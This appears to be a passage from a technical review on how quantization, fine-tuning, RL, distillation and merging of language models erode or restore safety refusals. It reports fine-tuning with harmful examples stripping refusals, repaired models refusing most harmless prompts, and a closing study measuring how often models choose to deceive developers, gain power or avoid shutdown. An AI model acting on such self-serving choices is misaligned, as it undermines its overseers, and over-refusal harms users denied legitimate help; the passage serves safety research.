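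Duddu and colleagues checked Def\Con's predictions against eight combinations of defences from earlier work and 30 that they tested themselves on two image datasets. The predictions were correct for seven of the eight and 27 of the 30. Because most combinations were compatible, the team also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting combinations. It was 90% for the eight earlier combinations and 81% for the 30 new ones, and the latter figure rose to 86% after better settings resolved one conflict that Def\Con had missed. A simpler rule, which predicts a conflict only when both defences act at the same point, scored 40% and 36%, below the 50% that would result from calling every combination compatible.

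All five conflicts that Def\Con correctly predicted among the new pairs were between a backdoor watermark and a defence against backdoors. One conflict it missed is more like the one between safety training and compression. Duddu and colleagues used adversarial training to make classifiers resist deliberately altered images, then pruned the classifiers to remove backdoors. Accuracy on altered images fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on one dataset and from 37.4% to zero on the other. Def\Con had predicted no conflict because adversarial training does not rely on a weakness. Duddu and colleagues suspect that pruning removed the weights that made the models robust.

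The same limitation would lead to wrong predictions about language models. Safety training followed by quantization would always count as compatible, since refusal doesn't rely on a weakness that quantization removes, yet Kadadekar's GPTQ-quantized copy of Llama 3.2 1B lost most of the original's refusals. Safety training followed by more fine-tuning would always count as a conflict, because both change the whole model during training, but Fraser and colleagues made a model slightly safer by fine-tuning it on its own answers.

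## Should a model be compressed before, during or after its last training?

A developer who controls the whole pipeline can compress a model before, during or after its last training stage. But a customer with one small GPU may have to fine-tune a copy that is already quantized, and an intermediary who repackages a finished model can only compress it at the end. Training after compression can repair some of the damage. But further training is also a common way for a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the timing that gives the best accuracy may not be the safest.

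### Pruning before fine-tuning

In their 2024 study of pruning and quantization, Xu and colleagues also compared pruning before and after supervised fine-tuning. They removed half the weights of the 7B Llama 2 base model and then fine-tuned it on a public set of instructions. They also fine-tuned the same base model first and pruned it afterwards. The table shows results on three tests: MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores conversations out of 10; MMLU; and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Without pruning, the fine-tuned model scored 5.93 on MT-Bench, 48.8 on MMLU and 57.7 on TruthfulQA.

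| Pruning method | MT-Bench: prune first | Tune first | MMLU: prune first | Tune first | TruthfulQA: prune first | Tune first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude (smallest weights) | 5.09 | 2.68 | 38.6 | 31.1 | 37.5 | 30.5 |
| SparseGPT | 5.18 | 4.12 | 41.5 | 39.6 | 36.5 | 57.5 |
| Wanda | 5.25 | 3.86 | 39.6 | 36.7 | 35.9 | 41.9 |
| GBLM (also uses gradients) | 5.03 | 3.56 | 39.6 | 34.5 | 35.9 | 37.9 |

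Xu and colleagues repeated all four comparisons with a stricter pattern that removes four of every eight neighbouring weights. Pruning before SFT gave better MT-Bench and MMLU scores in all eight cases. They attribute this to SFT adapting the remaining weights to the loss of the others. The gap was smallest for SparseGPT, which fits this explanation because SparseGPT is the only one of the four methods that adjusts the remaining weights itself, leaving less for SFT to repair.

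The other results were mixed. Each order scored higher on TruthfulQA in four of the eight cases, and the model that SparseGPT pruned last kept almost all of its original score. Pruning first usually led to less toxic text, though toxicity was below 1% in every model. It also led to more stereotyped answers overall when a question didn't contain enough information to choose between two groups of people. Xu and colleagues suspect that SFT makes text less toxic and answers more biased, and that both effects are stronger when SFT comes last. They did not measure refusal.

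The choice of compression method mattered at least as much as the order. Rounding the fine-tuned model to 4 bits with GPTQ reduced it to about a quarter of its original size. The resulting model scored 5.68 on MT-Bench, 41.5 on MMLU and 56.3 on TruthfulQA, matching or beating every pruned model on the first two tests. The team left quantization out of the order experiment because SFT cannot directly update quantized weights.

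### Fine-tuning a quantized model

QLoRA avoids that limit by freezing the 4-bit weights and training a 16-bit adapter on top of them. If W is the original weight matrix, E the rounding error and A the adapter's contribution, the model computes with W + E + A, and training changes only A.

*Toward Safe Quantization-Aware Fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that quantized models lose safety much more easily during fine-tuning than full-precision models do. Its theoretical analysis attributes two effects to the rounding error. The first is an initial safety shift. A normally starts at zero, so training begins from W + E instead of W. The second is a distorted optimisation path. The gradients come from the rounded model, so each update can differ from the one the original model would have received.

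The proposed remedy, ExSQF, addresses both effects. It reduces the early shift by setting the adapter's starting values from a combination of the rounding error and a projection based on a safety matrix. After training, a refinement step corrects deviations in the path. According to the paper, ExSQF restores safety better than earlier methods, including one designed for full-precision models, and preserves performance on the new task.

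Compression may not always make a model less safe before fine-tuning begins. In Kaya's experiments, plain 4-bit rounding made Llama refuse more disguised requests. It is unknown whether fine-tuning the rounded model would undo this.

*Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026), a small experiment, does not show that quantization makes a model more vulnerable. Le trained adapters for a 7B Llama 2 chat model and for a GPTQ copy of it, using 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. The attack success rate was 89.4% for the full-precision model and 83.7% for the quantized one. But with harmful examples in the data, both models lost most of their refusals, which left little room for quantization to raise the rate further. Two methods that project the adapter onto safety-related directions, or prune parts of it, kept the rate below 1% for both models.

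Fraser and colleagues used tests with self-written answers to identify new content as the main cause of lost safety. They also trained their adapters on 4-bit copies and did not repeat the training at full precision, so the same content could still harm a quantized model more than its original, as the ICML paper reports.

### How earlier stages affect later rounding

When compression comes last, its effect depends on the training before it. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, took published checkpoints from six model families and quantized them with GPTQ. They measured the damage in two ways. One was the percentage increase in loss. The other was the drop in accuracy as a share of the original error rate:

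(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (1 − accuracy before).

A fall from 70% to 64%, for example, gives 0.06/0.30, or 0.2.

In a test on the 3B model SmolLM3, the checkpoint from each training stage was rounded to 3 bits. Training on long documents made the model less sensitive to rounding. The next stage, midtraining on reasoning, made it much more sensitive. SFT and a form of preference optimisation then reduced the sensitivity again. The released model is a weighted average of the checkpoint after preference optimisation (90%) and an earlier midtraining checkpoint (10%), and rounding harmed it less than either of those checkpoints.

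These measurements show that a later stage can reduce a model's sensitivity to rounding as well as increase it. They cannot show which part of a stage is responsible, because the data, objective and learning rate all changed between stages, and the team had only one model with one order of stages. The evidence on the learning rate is stronger. During SmolLM3's pretraining, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed almost level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply when the rate fell. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained 160-million-weight models on 10 to 100 billion tokens. After the learning rate had fallen, rounding damaged all of them to a similar degree, however long they had trained.

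This matches the sharpness that Rofin and colleagues measured in the same model. A developer who plans to quantize the final model could therefore quantize a copy after each stage and compare the damage. The tests covered loss and accuracy on twelve benchmarks, so they do not show which stages make refusals more fragile.

### Repairing a finished model with distillation

Quantization-aware distillation compresses a finished model, then trains the compressed copy to imitate the original. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA uses it. NVFP4 is NVIDIA's 4-bit floating-point format, which gives every block of 16 values its own scale.

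The method starts with two copies of the finished model. The teacher runs at full precision and never changes. The student keeps precise weights in the background but rounds them to 4-bit values every time it processes a text. Both copies read the same text and predict each next token. The training loss is the difference between their predictions,

L = Σ p_teacher(y) · log(p_teacher(y) / p_student(y)),

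where the sum runs over every possible next token y. Training then adjusts the student's precise weights to reduce this loss, and the developer finally exports the rounded version.

Rounding interferes with gradient descent because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true gradient is almost always zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, so small changes can accumulate in the unrounded weights. For example, if the available values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3, but a hundred training steps of 0.0005 bring it to 0.37, which rounds to 0.4. In the unlearning experiments, 16-bit storage discarded many small steps before they could add up.

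Ordinary quantization-aware training uses the same simulated rounding but trains the model to predict the next token in a dataset. Xin and colleagues compared it with distillation on a 49B Llama Nemotron model. On held-out text, quantization-aware training matched the original's loss of 0.408, but its predictions differed from the original's by 0.311, measured by the formula above. Distillation had a slightly higher loss, 0.416, but a difference of only 0.004. Quantization-aware training had in effect become another post-training stage, which changed the model's behaviour even though its loss had returned to the original level.

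That matters most for models that have gone through RL. Repeating the original pipeline with simulated rounding would mean rerunning SFT, every round of RL and any merging of checkpoints, and outsiders rarely have the data. The practical alternative is one short round of training on the old SFT data, but the answers in that data date from before RL, so training on them can pull the model back towards its earlier behaviour. The teacher has already been through RL, so its predictions on the same text reflect what it learned there.

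The results, in percent, bear this out:

| Model and test | Original | Rounded only | Quantization-aware training | Quantization-aware distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 32.3 | 41.5 | 45.6 |
| Llama Nemotron Super 49B, GPQA | 66.5 | 62.1 | 63.3 | 64.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, AIME 2025 | 71.1 | 69.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B V2, GPQA | 64.0 | 59.0 | 56.9 | 62.7 |
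| AceReason Nemotron 7B, AIME 2025 | 63.5 | 58.7 | 46.1 | 62.0 |
| AceReason Nemotron 7B, LiveCodeBench | 54.3 | 52.0 | 45.9 | 53.3 |

AceReason learned mathematics and code largely through RL, and quantization-aware training lowered its accuracy much more than rounding alone did. In a vision-language model that had gone through only one SFT stage, the two training methods did equally well. The comparison with rounding alone slightly favours both methods, because the team chose each trained model from ten checkpoints partly by its benchmark scores.

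Distillation did not require the original data either. AceReason scored 62.0% on AIME 2025 after distillation on code alone, the same as with mathematics and code together. Even random tokens gave 60.0%, slightly better than plain rounding, but they gave no improvement on two other tests. Training used between 0.3 billion and 6 billion tokens, a small fraction of what is used in pretraining.

NVIDIA has released 4-bit checkpoints made this way, including one of Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30B model. In that pipeline, compression comes after SFT and several stages of RL, and distillation is the last training the model receives. The team also kept the most sensitive layers at 16 bits.

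In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained similar gains with their own software. They are not the team that tested pruning before SFT. On the 9B Qwen3.5 model, plain NVFP4 rounding lowered the average score over eight benchmarks from 71.7% to 65.4%, and distillation raised it to 68.9%. In the coarser MXFP4 format, distillation reached 66.0% and GPTQ only 56.4%. Training an adapter instead of all the weights cut the memory needed from 167 to 57 gigabytes, but the best adapter averaged 68.0%, and larger adapters did no better than small ones.

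### Reinforcement learning at low precision

Distillation repairs a model after RL, but a developer can also run RL on the rounded model, so that the rewards depend on how the compressed version performs. The *QATFactory* software does this with two servers. The first runs a 4-bit copy of the model, which generates several answers to each problem, and a checking program scores them. The second holds the precise weights, simulates the rounding while it computes the update, and sends a newly rounded copy back to the first. Users will therefore run the same 4-bit model that generates answers during training.

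The team tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base with 1,024 steps of training on mathematics problems. They also ran the same RL at 16 bits and rounded the result. These are the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before RL | RL at 16 bits | RL at 16 bits, then rounded to 4 | RL at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5.8 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 20.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 17.1 | 13.8 | 16.7 |
| MATH-500 | 35.4 | 82.5 | 76.3 | 80.4 |
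| OlympiadBench | 18.4 | 49.0 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.5 | 91.9 | 85.6 | 87.9 |
| Average | 21.0 | 52.1 | 48.1 | 50.8 |

Rounding after RL lowered scores by 4.0 points on average, and RL at low precision avoided about two-thirds of that loss. It was also faster, because generating answers takes most of the time in RL and 4-bit arithmetic shortened each step from 41.8 to 34.0 seconds.

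The comparison model was compressed only by plain rounding, so the experiment does not show that compressing during RL is better than compressing afterwards with the best available method. In the same team's tests on Qwen3.5, distillation scored 3.5 points higher than plain rounding, so RL at 16 bits followed by distillation might match or beat RL at 4 bits. The paper reports one training run for each version, and AIME has only 30 problems a year, so differences of a point or less on AIME mean little.

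Low-precision RL can also fail badly when the model writes its answers at one precision and is updated at another. The RL update assumes that the model being trained wrote the answers. That assumption is wrong if a 4-bit copy writes them and the update uses the 16-bit weights without simulated rounding. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, with this mismatch, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on GSM8K was 78.0% in the HiF4 format and 50.6% in MXFP4, worse than when both steps ran at 4 bits. Writing the answers at high precision restored nearly all of the accuracy, even with 4-bit updates. Most of the damage came from rounding the activations, the signals that pass between layers, while the model wrote its answers.

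*QaRL* (2026) found that a 30B Qwen3 model scored 5.5 points higher on mathematics problems when the training pass simulated the rounding used by the copy that wrote the answers, which supports matching the two. The paper also found that quantized models tend to produce repetitive or garbled text in long answers, and its method limits how much such answers can affect an update.

### What the safety tests cover

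Researchers have tested many models for safety after post-training quantization, but the studies discussed above of quantization-aware distillation and RL measured accuracy, mostly in mathematics, science and code. The closest safety results are conflicting and come from older forms of quantization-aware training.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, compared several methods on 7B chat models. AQLM is a post-training method that includes some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT trains all the weights with simulated rounding, and QLoRA trains only an adapter. Each method used ten harmless conversations as its data. The table gives attack success rates in percent:

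| Method | Llama 2: 8-bit | 4-bit | Gemma: 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model (16-bit) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that quantization-aware training generally preserves more safety than post-training quantization if the data are harmless. The table supports this by a small margin for LLM-QAT and contradicts it for QLoRA. Their conclusion also relies on a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama that fulfilled 42.4% of requests. They measured that rate under a different attack, which changes the sampling settings, and the unquantized model already fulfilled 29.8% of requests under the same attack.

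The 8-bit copies were 9 to 41 points worse than the originals, and going from 8 to 4 bits added at most another 2.3 points. Since 8-bit rounding alone does little harm in most other tests, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the damage. The study did not test this by fine-tuning a full-precision copy on the same ten conversations.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, tested 66 quantized versions of four models and reached the opposite conclusion. QLoRA and training with the straight-through estimator produced less safe models than the post-training methods did, though no method was best across all tests. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) reviews earlier work and likewise finds that quantization-aware training tends to weaken safety,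 while the results for post-training quantization are inconclusive.

Part of the disagreement arises because "quantization-aware training" can mean either light adjustments to rounding or ordinary fine-tuning of a quantized model. Fine-tuning carries the usual risks of training on new data. Distillation from the original model should be less risky because it gives the student no new answers to learn, and a perfect copy would refuse whatever the teacher refuses. But a student can match its teacher closely on mathematics and code and still answer a few narrow types of request that the teacher refuses. Developers could easily check for this by giving both models the same harmful requests. *Q-realign* (2026) instead uses the quantization step itself to restore safety after fine-tuning.

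Low-precision RL is harder to check because the finished model has no full-precision original to compare it with. The unrounded weights still exist, but training has fitted them to work after rounding. A developer could compare the model's refusals with those of the checkpoint before RL, but that would not separate the effect of rounding from the effect of RL. To do that, the developer would also have to run the same RL at full precision and lose the time saved.

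## Can training stages be combined, or their losses repaired afterwards?

Developers can train a model for several goals at once, or run the stages in sequence and then use saved checkpoints to restore lost skills. In small and medium models, both approaches recover much of what sequential training loses in skills such as mathematics and search. There is much less evidence on refusal, and in one experiment that measured it, the repaired models also refused most harmless requests that looked dangerous.

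### Training for two goals at once

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that training in sequence can fall permanently short of the best compromise. Write f_DPO and f_SFT for the losses of the two stages, and λ for the weight, between 0 and 1, that the developer gives to DPO. The best compromise is the model with the lowest value of

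λ · f_DPO + (1 − λ) · f_SFT.

According to the theorem, for some datasets DPO followed by SFT ends on average a fixed distance above this lowest value, however long both stages run.

The earlier example with the losses x² and (x − 2)² shows how this can happen. The second stage left x at 2, although the best compromise was 1. Running both stages for longer would not close this gap, but stopping the second stage when x reached 1 would.

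The theorem proves only that such datasets exist, not how common they are or how large the gap is in practice. It also relies on a simplified model in which the probability of an answer is a softmax, proportional to exp(θᵀφ). Here φ is a fixed list of numbers that describes the prompt and answer, and training changes only θ. This matches a real language model only if training is limited to its output layer. The theorem also assumes DPO followed by SFT, with the same number of steps for each. That order is closer to what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished model than to a developer's usual pipeline.

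The obvious remedy is to minimise the weighted sum directly, but each step then has to process two kinds of data and compute two losses. On a 1B Pythia model, this took over 50% longer than training in sequence. Fernando and colleagues therefore propose two methods that update the model for only one goal at a time:

- ALRIGHT flips a weighted coin before each step. With probability λ the step uses the DPO loss, and otherwise it uses the SFT loss. On average this follows the weighted sum, and in the simplified model the gap to the best compromise shrinks towards zero, at a rate of log T/√T after T steps.
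- MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is from the best value it could reach alone, multiplies the two distances by λ and 1 − λ, and updates the model for whichever goal is further behind. The developer first has to estimate those best values by training on each goal separately.

They tested both methods by training adapters for an 8B Llama 3 model on a set of instructions and a set of human preferences. The win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one in the preference data. The sequential runs gave DPO a quarter, half or three quarters of the training, to match λ. All figures are percentages:

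| Method | MMLU: λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Win rate: λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

The two methods raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points over sequential training and took little extra time. The effect on general knowledge is less clear. Two of the six MMLU scores are below the sequential ones, although Fernando and colleagues describe the gains as consistent. The sequential win rate fell when DPO's share rose from half to three quarters, so random variation may amount to several points, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 20.

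Both methods need the two datasets at the same time, which rules them out for most customers who fine-tune a released model.

### One RL run or several

Large pipelines must also choose whether to mix RL tasks in one stage or train them in separate stages, and many do both. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes a 744B model from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports steady gains in mathematics, science, code and tool use from a first RL stage that mixed the four in roughly equal parts. Later RL stages trained agent tasks and general answer quality separately.

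NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) instead uses RL to train on one domain after another and argues that this form of RL resists forgetting. Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), still needed a repair stage. It trains on instruction following first, then on a mix of tool use, science and answer formats, and then adds a distillation stage meant to "mitigate performance degradation". Four more RL stages follow, for human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering, so the distillation stage cannot repair any damage they cause.

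Mixed RL avoids having to choose an order for the stages, but it needs every task and reward program at once, and a change to one domain may force the developer to retune the whole run. The alternative is to train a separate specialist for each domain from the same checkpoint and combine them at the end. According to *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (Qiu, 2026), DeepSeek-V4 does this by replacing mixed RL with a single stage in which the specialists teach one student. *ACLArena*, which reports the four-skill experiment by Wang and colleagues, adds that these teachers supply probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which makes the training signal less noisy.

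Mixed RL has had varying success in tests. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on two sets of three domains. Mixed RL achieved 92% to 104% of the specialists' gains over the starting model. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found that it achieved only 49% in a model with 3 billion weights. Neither team ran RL on the same domains in sequence, so these results do not show whether mixing is better. Qiu cites a closer comparison by Ma and colleagues, in which distilling specialists together scored 0.937 and sequential RL scored 0.775, on a scale where 0 is the starting model and 1 is the level of the specialists.

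**Merging weights.** Specialists that share a starting checkpoint can also be combined without further training. If θ₀ is that checkpoint and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are the specialists, the merged model is

θ₀ + c₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + c₂(θ₂ − θ₀) + …,

where each c sets how much of a specialist's change to include. Computing this takes minutes on an ordinary processor, though finding good values for c requires testing on GPUs. The RL updates for different skills in *ACLArena* were almost perpendicular, so adding such changes together would not cancel them out. One skill can still suffer if its loss curves steeply along another's change.

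In tests by Xie, Friedman and colleagues, merging kept 99% of the specialists' gains in an 8B model and 87% in a 1.7B model. It worked better for three different kinds of skill (97% on average) than for three similar agent tasks (88%). Gao and colleagues got 72% from a scaled sum of the changes but 33% from a plain average, so the coefficients matter a lot.

### Learning from earlier checkpoints

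On-policy distillation can repair a model after its stages have run in sequence. GLM-5 ends its pipeline this way, with the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers. The process for a single mathematics problem is as follows:

1. The current model, which is the student, writes an answer to a problem from the reasoning stage's training set.
2. The checkpoint from the end of the reasoning stage reads that answer. It writes nothing itself, but at each position it gives the probability it would have assigned to the student's token.
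3. The training step makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

Prompts from the general RL stage go to that stage's checkpoint instead, and the team mixes the prompts so that the student learns the different skills together.

In ordinary RL, the advantage of an answer depends on its reward. Here each token has its own advantage,

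log(p_teacher / p_student).

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, it is about −1.1. The student therefore learns from every token, even when the final answer is wrong. Training also no longer needs a group of answers to compare. *GLM-5* uses one answer per prompt in this stage and 32 in its reasoning RL.

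Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the advantage is the negative of the reverse KL divergence,

Σ p_student(y) · log(p_student(y) / p_teacher(y)),

so training reduces this divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. The formula for quantization-aware distillation was the forward version, with teacher and student swapped. The two versions treat missing options differently. Suppose a teacher is equally likely to choose either of two good search queries, and the student always chooses the first. The reverse KL is then only log 2, or about 0.69, while the forward KL is infinite. Reverse KL strongly discourages text that the teacher finds unlikely, but it puts less pressure on the student to keep all of the teacher's options.

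Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with search tasks, where training on reverse KL alone collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the student concentrating on one option where the teacher gave weight to several. They kept reverse KL and added a forward KL term at tokens where the teacher's predictions were uncertain.

### Which repair works best?

Qiu notes that the reports on GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 do not compare repairing a sequence with training one student from all the specialists at once. The controlled evidence comes from smaller models. Wang and colleagues applied three repairs to the 8B model that had gone through mathematics, search, e-commerce and instruction training in turn:

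- In multi-teacher distillation, the checkpoint from the end of each stage taught the final model its own skill.
- In self-distilled fine-tuning, the final model went through SFT on successful answers from four specialists, each trained separately from the base model.
- In merging, the team took a plain average of the four stage checkpoints.

They also designed a model with several adapters, which they call a mixture of low-rank experts. It starts with SFT on the specialists' answers, then trains separate adapters with RL, and a router chooses among them for each task. These are the scores, in percent:

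| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2026) | Search (Natural Questions) | E-commerce (τ³-Bench retail) | Instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best specialist for each task | 25.8 | 49.9 | 33.2 | 86.2 |
| After all four stages | 10.2 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |
| + multi-teacher distillation | 21.3 | 45.2 | 27.7 | 84.6 |
| + self-distilled fine-tuning | 22.3 | 48.3 | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| Merged checkpoints | 14.8 | 39.0 | 11.8 | 74.6 |
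| Separate adapters with a router | 21.0 | 49.7 | 32.9 | 85.0 |

Distillation recovered most of the lost mathematics and search skill with little loss in the other two skills. Self-distilled fine-tuning recovered slightly more but badly damaged instruction following, even though its data included answers from the instruction specialist. It also changed the weights much more than distillation did. Separate adapters gave the best overall balance, perhaps because later training no longer has to alter the weights that hold an earlier skill. However, this system needs a router and several sets of added weights, so it doesn't fit everything into one set.

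A skill without its own teacher may get worse during the repair. In another test, Wang and colleagues used only the search checkpoint to teach the model that had just finished e-commerce training. Its search score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but its retail score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. They conclude that the e-commerce skill largely survived, which seems inconsistent with the retail score falling by more than half. Four other scores for this model are identical to those of the self-distilled model in the main comparison, so the results may contain a copying error.

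The poor result for fine-tuning may also depend on the training recipe. In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with SFT on the specialists' successful answers and with two intermediate methods. They tuned each method's learning rate separately and started every student from the same checkpoint as its specialists. For the 8B Qwen3 model, all four methods recovered 97% to 99% of the specialists' gains. Across the four models, on-policy distillation had no consistent advantage in recovering skills. It also used far more compute, taking 383 GPU-hours on one set of domains and 416 on the other, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT. These figures exclude the one-time generation of the specialists' answers.

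The team also repeated four published comparisons that had favoured on-policy distillation. In the setting from *Open-MOPD*, their first SFT run scored 23.8. Tuning the learning rate and keeping only the specialists' successful answers raised this to 32.1, compared with 32.6 for on-policy distillation. The gap also shrank in the other three comparisons, though on-policy distillation stayed almost three points ahead in two of them. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) likewise concludes that training on stored answers from the student is often better than generating new ones throughout training.

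On-policy distillation preserved skills outside the training domains somewhat better than SFT. Averaged over all the models, scores on tests of those skills fell by 2.5 points with on-policy distillation and 3.6 with SFT. The difference was much larger when 8B specialists taught a 1.7B student. Scores then fell by 3.3 points with on-policy distillation and 14.8 with SFT, although SFT recovered 99% of the teachers' gains on three agent tasks and on-policy distillation only 73%. This matters for safety because refusal is outside the training domains whenever the repair includes no harmful requests. However, the tests covered mathematics, knowledge and similar skills, so the result may not extend to refusal.

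### When distillation misses a skill

Gao and colleagues found that plain multi-teacher distillation recovered only 36% of the specialists' gains in their 3B model. Instruction following did worst. It supplied 20.3% of the prompts but, because its answers were short, only 0.99% of the training tokens. The team gave the domains a fairer share of the tokens, put more training into skills where the student lagged behind its teachers, and updated the student's probabilities before every step. With these changes, recovery rose to 83%. Xie, Friedman and colleagues used a loss that averages over the tokens within each answer first, which stops long answers from dominating and may partly explain their better results.

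Refusals are often short as well. If a developer mixes harmful prompts with long mathematics problems, the harmful prompts could therefore make up a reasonable share of all prompts but contribute almost none of the training signal. Gao and colleagues did not test this.

How much a student gains from distillation also depends on how its teacher was trained. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) distilled five specialists into a 4B Qwen3 model. The finance specialist, trained with RL, scored 75.0, and the student reached 74.3. The tool-use specialist, trained with SFT, scored 66.7, but the student improved only from 5.3 to 7.9. Because the student generates all the text used in distillation, it may never reach the situations where an SFT-trained teacher could teach it something new.

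Their remedy alternates distillation with merging. After every 25 training steps, they find the skills on which the student has recovered 60% or less of the teacher's gain, and for each one they add 0.3 times the corresponding teacher's weight change to the student. This raised the average recovery from 43% to 87%, and tool use to 69.3. Alternating worked better than applying the same total weight changes at the start, which gave 79%.

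### Do the repairs restore refusals?

Of these comparisons, only Qiu's includes safety tests. Qiu took five public specialists trained from a 1.5B DeepSeek model and distilled them into the original model in the order logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following. The safety stage lowered the average on nine reasoning and coding tests from 49.1 to 39.5, and instruction training then raised it to 45.5.

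Qiu compared a final repair like GLM-5's, which needs every stage's checkpoint, with a method called replay. During each new stage, replay mixes in prompts from earlier domains and uses the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher for those prompts, so the developer has to keep only one old model. Light replay added 28 training steps in total, and heavy replay added 70. With light replay, the average on the nine reasoning and coding tests was still at least 48.2 after the safety stage. With heavy replay, it was 50.6 after all five stages.

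The safety score in this table averages three tests. Two reward the refusal of harmful requests, and the third, XSTest, rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous. The last column recalculates the overall average with equal weight on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones:

| Method | Safety | Average of all 14 tests | Average with balanced safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential distillation | 39.3 | 42.9 | 45.8 |
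| + final repair | 53.6 | 48.6 | 46.9 |
| Light replay | 48.7 | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Heavy replay | 53.3 | 49.0 | 47.5 |
| All five specialists at once | 55.3 | 49.0 | 47.6 |
| Merging the five specialists | 54.6 | 52.3 | 54.0 |

By the ordinary average, the final repair recovers nearly all of the performance lost by training in sequence, and heavy replay does equally well without the stored checkpoints. However, both made the model refuse far too much. It answered 94.7% of the harmless XSTest prompts after sequential distillation, but only between 16% and 27% after the final repair or heavy replay. The safety specialist answered only 25.2%, so the student seems to have copied the specialist's excessive caution along with its refusals. With light replay, the model answered at least 71% of the harmless prompts. It also refused fewer of the harmful ones, but still had the highest balanced score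 of the trained versions.

Merging did best overall, but the conditions were unusually favourable because the specialists all came from the same small model and their weights differed from its weights by at most 0.5%. A good average score can also hide a loss of safety. When Qiu merged the specialists one at a time, as a developer would if they became available at different times, the model scored 50.4 on average but gave safe answers to only 19.6% of the harmful prompts in StrongREJECT, compared with 91.1% with heavy replay.

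These results cover one small model and one order of domains. They suggest that distillation can restore refusals, but a developer who wants a balanced model needs a balanced teacher and has to test the teacher on harmless requests before starting the repair.

A customer could try the same repair without the developer's training data, because the released model can serve as the teacher. Qiu cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which fine-tuning an 8B Qwen3 model on internal documents lowered its instruction-following score from 85 to 79. Distillation from the earlier model, using prompts unrelated to the documents, raised it to 83. Restoring refusals would probably require including harmful requests among the prompts, because distillation corrects only the answers the student writes.

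## Can safety be made to survive later stages?

Repairing a model only works if somebody notices that its safety has degraded and still has a suitable teacher model. Developers can also try to make safety harder to damage, either before safety training, during it, or while a customer fine-tunes the finished model. Several methods work well against the one kind of later change each was tested on. They may not protect against other changes, because a model's loss can be flat in the direction of quantization errors but steep in the direction of fine-tuning.

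### Before safety training

The earliest place to act is the pretraining text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model picks up the behaviour of the AI systems described in its training text. They pretrained 6.9B-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added about 1% synthetic text, such as news stories, research papers and fiction. In these documents, an AI system faces a high-stakes choice, for example whether to deceive its developers, and does the right thing. All the models then went through the same SFT and DPO, both of which included safety examples.

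Each question in their test describes a situation and offers two actions, one of which serves the AI system's own ends, such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The test doesn't measure refusal. Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the self-serving action 45% of the time and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. After post-training, with a prompt telling both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. The documents covered the situations in these questions, but before post-training the benefit was about as large on questions for which the team had written no documents (40% and 6%).

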